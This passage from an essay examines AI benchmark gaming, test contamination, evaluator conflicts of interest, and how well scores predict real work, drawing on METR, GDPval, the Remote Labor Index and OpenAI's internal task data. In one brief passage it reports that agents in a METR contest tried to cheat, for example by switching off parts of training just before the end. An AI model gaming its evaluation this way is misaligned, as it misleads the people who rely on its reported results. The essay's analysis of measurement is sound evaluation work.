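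Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating both. Such a company could favor its clients without meaning to. In a simulation, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer 10,000 prompts, and trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 49 percent of the time, and Claude chose it 61 percent. Neither copy had seen the test questions, so sharing a judge's preferences was enough to shift the results. Human experts might be more or less biased than these AI judges. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, as firms in other industries must, and keep evaluation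 separate from sales.

### Telling gaming from real improvement

Most of these cases could have arisen without intent to deceive. ERNIE's ability to recite a test in order suggests that its training data included whole test files, but doesn't show how they got there. Choosing the best of several versions before a release is ordinary engineering, and so is training a model on programming problems if customers want help with programming.

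One test for deliberate gaming is whether the company would lose the benefit of its score by explaining how it got it. A company can say "we trained our model on a lot of programming" and its score will impress people just as much. If Meta had written beside its rating that users could not download the version that was rated, the rating would have been much less useful to it. By this standard, gaming depends on what readers believe about a score as well as on how the company achieved it.

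Real improvements can also look like gaming. After o3's score on FrontierMath jumped, people learned that OpenAI had access to the benchmark and were reasonably suspicious. But AI systems have since solved famous open problems, whose answers couldn't have leaked because nobody had them. This makes it very unlikely that the later rise in FrontierMath scores was mainly memorization, though it doesn't prove that o3's original score was right. OpenAI's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness also looked suspicious, but the change only let the model retain its earlier reasoning.

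Statistical checks can't always distinguish leaked test questions from real improvement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for shifts in a benchmark's scores after its release, relative to scores on other benchmarks. Leaked questions could cause such a shift, but so could developers noticing a weakness and fixing it. A suspicious jump is therefore a good reason to test the model on new questions, but it doesn't prove that the old ones leaked.

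### What the defenses cost

Keeping the questions private is the most obvious defense, but it makes them harder to check. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tests. With a private benchmark, everyone else has to trust the owner to find such faults and to keep the questions from favored companies. The questions also become less secret with use, because evaluators usually have to send them to a company's own servers to test its model. "Hidden" tests are not always private either. The SWE-bench Verified tests are hidden only from the model while it works, and anyone can find them online.

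Replacing the questions regularly avoids much of this. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests how well base models compress newly published text, which amounts to how well they predict it. New text is plentiful and a computer can score the results, but people have to write the questions for most abilities on an AGI checklist. The bigger problem is that scores from different versions are hard to compare. If this year's questions are easier than last year's, scores will rise even if the models haven't improved. Evaluators can link the two versions by giving both to the same models, but Costa found that a precise link takes many shared models. They can also keep some old questions in every version, but those are the questions most likely to leak.

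Rewording questions takes little work and keeps scores more comparable with earlier results. Its main weakness is that developers can also train on rewordings. In Xiao and Cheng's data, rewording detected none of the models trained on the paraphrases, and only newly written questions identified them. Rewording can also change the difficulty. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version, so without a clean model for comparison, evaluators would have accused nearly every developer of cheating.

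Independent audits can catch faults that no other defense would, but they take a lot of skilled labor. The original review of SWE-bench problems took about 5,100 individual assessments and still let through at least 82 faulty problems. The 2026 audit needed over 800 more assessments for just 138 problems. The best place to start is probably the questions that top models still get wrong. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a benchmark is contaminated and nearly saturated, most of its useful information comes from the few questions that remain difficult and have not leaked. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the difficult questions were faulty, so scores near the top carried very little information. Removing faulty questions also changes the test, which again makes old and new scores harder to compare.

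Using many benchmarks makes it harder for a company to benefit from an inflated score on one of them. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's combined index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, while a special version of the model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Running dozens of benchmarks is expensive, though, and it helps less if the same problem affects them all.

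The earlier model of luck and ability can be used to estimate how much averaging several tests helps. Suppose ten tests measure the same ability, and the part of each score unrelated to ability varies as much as ability does. If the unrelated parts are independent, an AI model whose average score is 4 units above the norm should be about 3.6 units above it in ability, compared with 2 for a single test. If half of the unrelated variance is common to all ten tests, perhaps because some companies train on more test-like material than others, the estimate falls to about 2.6 units, and adding more tests of the same kind would barely raise it.

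### Whether a broad checklist is harder to game

A capability checklist gets less of this protection than its length suggests, because each heading measures a different ability. If a single test decides whether a system earns its points for planning, a company that games that test gets the points, however the system scores under the other headings.

*A Definition of AGI* argues that its list is more robust than a fixed dataset because graders choose their own tests. This removes the risk that a model has memorized one official set of questions. But developers can still use the published tasks and examples to decide what to train for, and a company can look for a favorable combination of tests and graders. The risk of selective reporting may therefore be greater than with a fixed test.

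For many headings, a broader checklist mainly makes scores more expensive to game. If preparing a model for one kind of exam costs $5 million, preparing it for ten kinds costs $50 million, which would stop a university group but not a leading AI company. Some of the work may also carry over from one heading to the next.

Other items are harder to game because the tester can make up the content after training. One example is the invented cipher in the memory tests of *A Definition of AGI*. Practice with other ciphers may help a system learn this one, but the system still has to remember what the tester said. A short checklist of such tests could be harder to game than a long one of familiar exams.

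Preparing for a broad enough checklist is the same as building the ability. If a company trained a system on everything a well-educated adult can do, and the system then did well on fresh tests in every area, it would be odd to call this cheating under a definition based on performance. The system could still fail Chollet's definition, which also considers how much practice it needed to perform that well.

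## Whether high scores carry over to real work

An AI system can earn a high score without gaming the benchmark and still do worse at work than the score suggests. Evaluators prefer tasks that they can describe completely, hand over all at once and score with a program, but much paid work is different. Lee observes that in an ordinary workplace, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

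METR openly acknowledges that its time-horizon tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes its list of differences. Because a program has to score every result, the tasks leave little room for value judgments. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake. A railway planner has to find out what drivers and passengers will accept, and may learn only months later that a timetable doesn't work. Answering 200 exam questions about timetables wouldn't show that a model can do this job.

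Benchmark makers often leave it unclear what their tests are supposed to show. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of construct validity by 29 experts, covered 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. The makers of about half the benchmarks gave no clear definition of the ability they wanted to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 percent of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from luck. These faults weaken the justification for the tests, but they don't settle whether scores predict success at work. Comparing scores with work directly gives better evidence of that.

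### Code that passes and code that people want

Programming has some of the best comparisons between benchmark scores and real work, because a program can test a piece of code and the project's maintainers can also say whether they would accept it.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. It typically lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was untidy. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed. The agent's work was therefore useful, but less so than one would expect from the pass rate.

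In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also showed them human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI solutions by that figure. For example, if maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's solutions, the adjusted rate is 50 percent.

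The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback. A human developer whose code gets a poor review would normally revise it and try again. The study therefore shows that the automatic score was too high, but not that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Automatic scores can also be too low, because some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions.

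Evaluators can instead build the maintainer's standard into the benchmark. The coding company Cognition did this with FrontierCode 2.0, which launched in October 2026 and grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A year earlier, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure how much harder it is to satisfy a maintainer.

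### Whether AI makes developers faster

Even AI-written code that a maintainer would merge may not save time, since someone has to explain the task and check the result. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

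This result was striking because the models of the time already did well on programming benchmarks. But it applies to a narrow group of developers, who had years of experience with their own code and high standards for it, which left less for the AI to add. The models are also very old by now.

METR then began a bigger trial, which had around 40 developers and about 300 completed tasks by the time of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The later results suggested a modest speed-up, the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts, but they are hard to interpret. Some developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which METR says complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. For example, if a task takes an hour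 by hand and 80 minutes with an agent, a developer running three agents side by side can finish three tasks in 80 minutes instead of three hours. Timing each task separately would show a slowdown, even though the developer's output had more than doubled.

METR has also tried counting money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested this in a public contest where volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 percent cut in training time. METR gave each of its AI models up to $10,000 to spend. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved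 about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but that most were minor adjustments. The agents also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. All the agents started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were gone. METR did not test the stronger models released in the summer and fall of 2026, and it tested agents working alone, although researchers normally work with agents.

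### Benchmarks of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use tasks that resemble paid jobs, yet a reader could draw opposite conclusions from them.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, averaging 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

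The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. Reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In May 2026, Marcus guessed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20 percent and perhaps under 10.

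Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. An AI that wins half its comparisons with experts on GDPval is as good as they are, even if a client would want changes to both pieces of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the work has to be good enough to pay for, a standard the human freelancers had all met. Its projects are also longer, and many require the AI to spot what is wrong in a drawing or animation, which the agents of 2025 did poorly. On GDPval, the AI mostly produces documents, spreadsheets and slides.

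Neither score is the share of a job that AI can do, because in both benchmarks someone has already decided what the task is and gathered the files. A consultant might spend most of the week on that preparation, and a model's score of 83 percent would not measure how well it could take over that part.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide among agents inside AI companies. Agents finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as when they look for security flaws or make a program run faster. They are much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary will do.

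In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that test judgment more directly. Newsroom America reports that they asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because designing evaluations is part of that research. However, these tasks are a small sample of judgment, and a design that METR can't use might suit someone else.

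Models are improving at this too. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model could evidently clear that bar without being useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is the time grading takes. A program can score a thousand solutions overnight, but an expert may need hours to judge one evaluation design, and a second expert may disagree.

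Some OpenAI researchers report a similar weakness, saying that agents still lack "research taste" in interviews described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra said all of its central ideas came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. These are recollections from a few people at one company, but they suggest that the human advantage in ideas may be shrinking.

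### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them in their work, rather than at artificial tasks. In November 2026, it estimated that agents had completed without help 46 percent of October's tasks that were estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

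Success depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October figures for communication, analysis and building infrastructure.

| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
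| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

This does not fit well with the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Code is easier to check than a status report, yet the lowest figure is for code. The coding tasks may be harder, or a fluent report may pass as a success without close checking. TechRadar notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

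Real tasks bring measurement problems that benchmarks avoid. For its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the rate of unaided success on tasks of that length was less than half the success rate.

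Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. OpenAI warned, as Infobae reports, that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement since March. Such changes could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, or lower it if they come to trust agents with harder problems.

Whether a 46 percent success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt by the agent is worthless. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average and saves almost an hour. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, it is quicker to do the task without the agent. Reliability therefore matters in practice, and Marcus complains that a 50 percent time horizon doesn't measure it.

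### Ramez Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He writes that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, the figure is about nine minutes. At the same success rate, benchmarks imply horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

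Naam estimated those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The estimates use a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. If a model's ECI estimate is off by five points, a 33-fold gap could really be about 17-fold or 66-fold. The longest 80 percent horizon that Naam cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though stronger models have appeared since.

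Naam's adjustments to the OpenAI data make the gap smaller. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. Naam reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the conclusions much.

A rough calculation gives a similar horizon. It fits a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the geometric midpoints of the two task-length ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

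| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation doesn't account for impossible tasks. If a tenth of the October tasks had been impossible for anyone, the success rates on the rest would have been 51 and 39 percent, and the 80 percent horizon would be 26 minutes. A small change in the success rate can therefore change the result a lot.

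The larger problem is that METR's hours and OpenAI's may not be comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, that alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold and correctly replies that the gaps are much larger, but a tenfold difference would still reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings. Separately, the 2.3-fold uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons could put the 33-fold gap anywhere from 14- to 76-fold.

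Even a true 33-fold gap would push a forecast back by only about 18 months, because it amounts to five doublings at 3.6 months each. If real work improved at the same rate as benchmark results, agents at OpenAI would reach an 80 percent horizon of nine hours around April 2028 with a 33-fold gap, and about a year sooner with a 3.3-fold gap.

Naam disputes that the rates are the same and says the gap is growing. The table supports this at 80 percent success, where the horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. At that rate, it would double every 19 months, and the five doublings needed to reach nine hours would take nearly eight years. At 50 percent success, the horizon doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend. If the 80 percent horizon grew at that rate, it would reach nine hours in a little over two years.

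The 80 percent figures are weaker evidence because they are inferred from tasks lasting hours. As with METR's own curve, large gains on long tasks can keep the 80 percent estimate low. Real data on short tasks would avoid this problem. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show whether the gap there is growing.

People disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's results, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had inferred short timelines from METR's graph and the ECI. Hanania also says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators. Those indicators don't clearly support their view, since the leading companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected.

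Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not guarantee that AI can do a week of someone's job, and the OpenAI data are the best available evidence of that. But the size of the gap between benchmark results and real work depends mostly on whose hours are being compared. Seven months of estimates from one company are also too little to show how fast the gap is growing.

### When scores understate ability

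In mathematics, by contrast, the FrontierMath scores of late 2025 gave little sign that in 2026 AI would solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, followed the Navier–Stokes result. In *AI #196*, Zvi credits the proof to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

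Even a perfect score on an exam such as FrontierMath could not have shown that a model could find a proof nobody had found, because exam writers need to know the answers.

An exam score also gives a poor idea of what a system can do with many attempts. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent. It would almost certainly fail a test that allowed a single attempt. But a computer can check each proof, so a company could run 300 attempts, discard the failures, and have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the model instead wrote 300 business plans and three were good, someone would have to find those three. Lewis similarly argues that any success rate at all on scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and that a higher one would merely be a bonus.

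Marcus's demand for 95 or 99 percent reliability is reasonable for an agent that sends its work straight to a customer, but it would have been the wrong standard for open problems in mathematics.

Software has similar examples. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, reports that agents writing a browser and a compiler did better than a simple reading of their time horizons, then measured in hours, would have suggested. The jobs were very well specified, and an agent writing a compiler can find many of its own mistakes by compiling programs and running them. Few companies can describe next quarter's work that precisely, but where they can, agents may be able to do far more than the agents' time horizons indicate.
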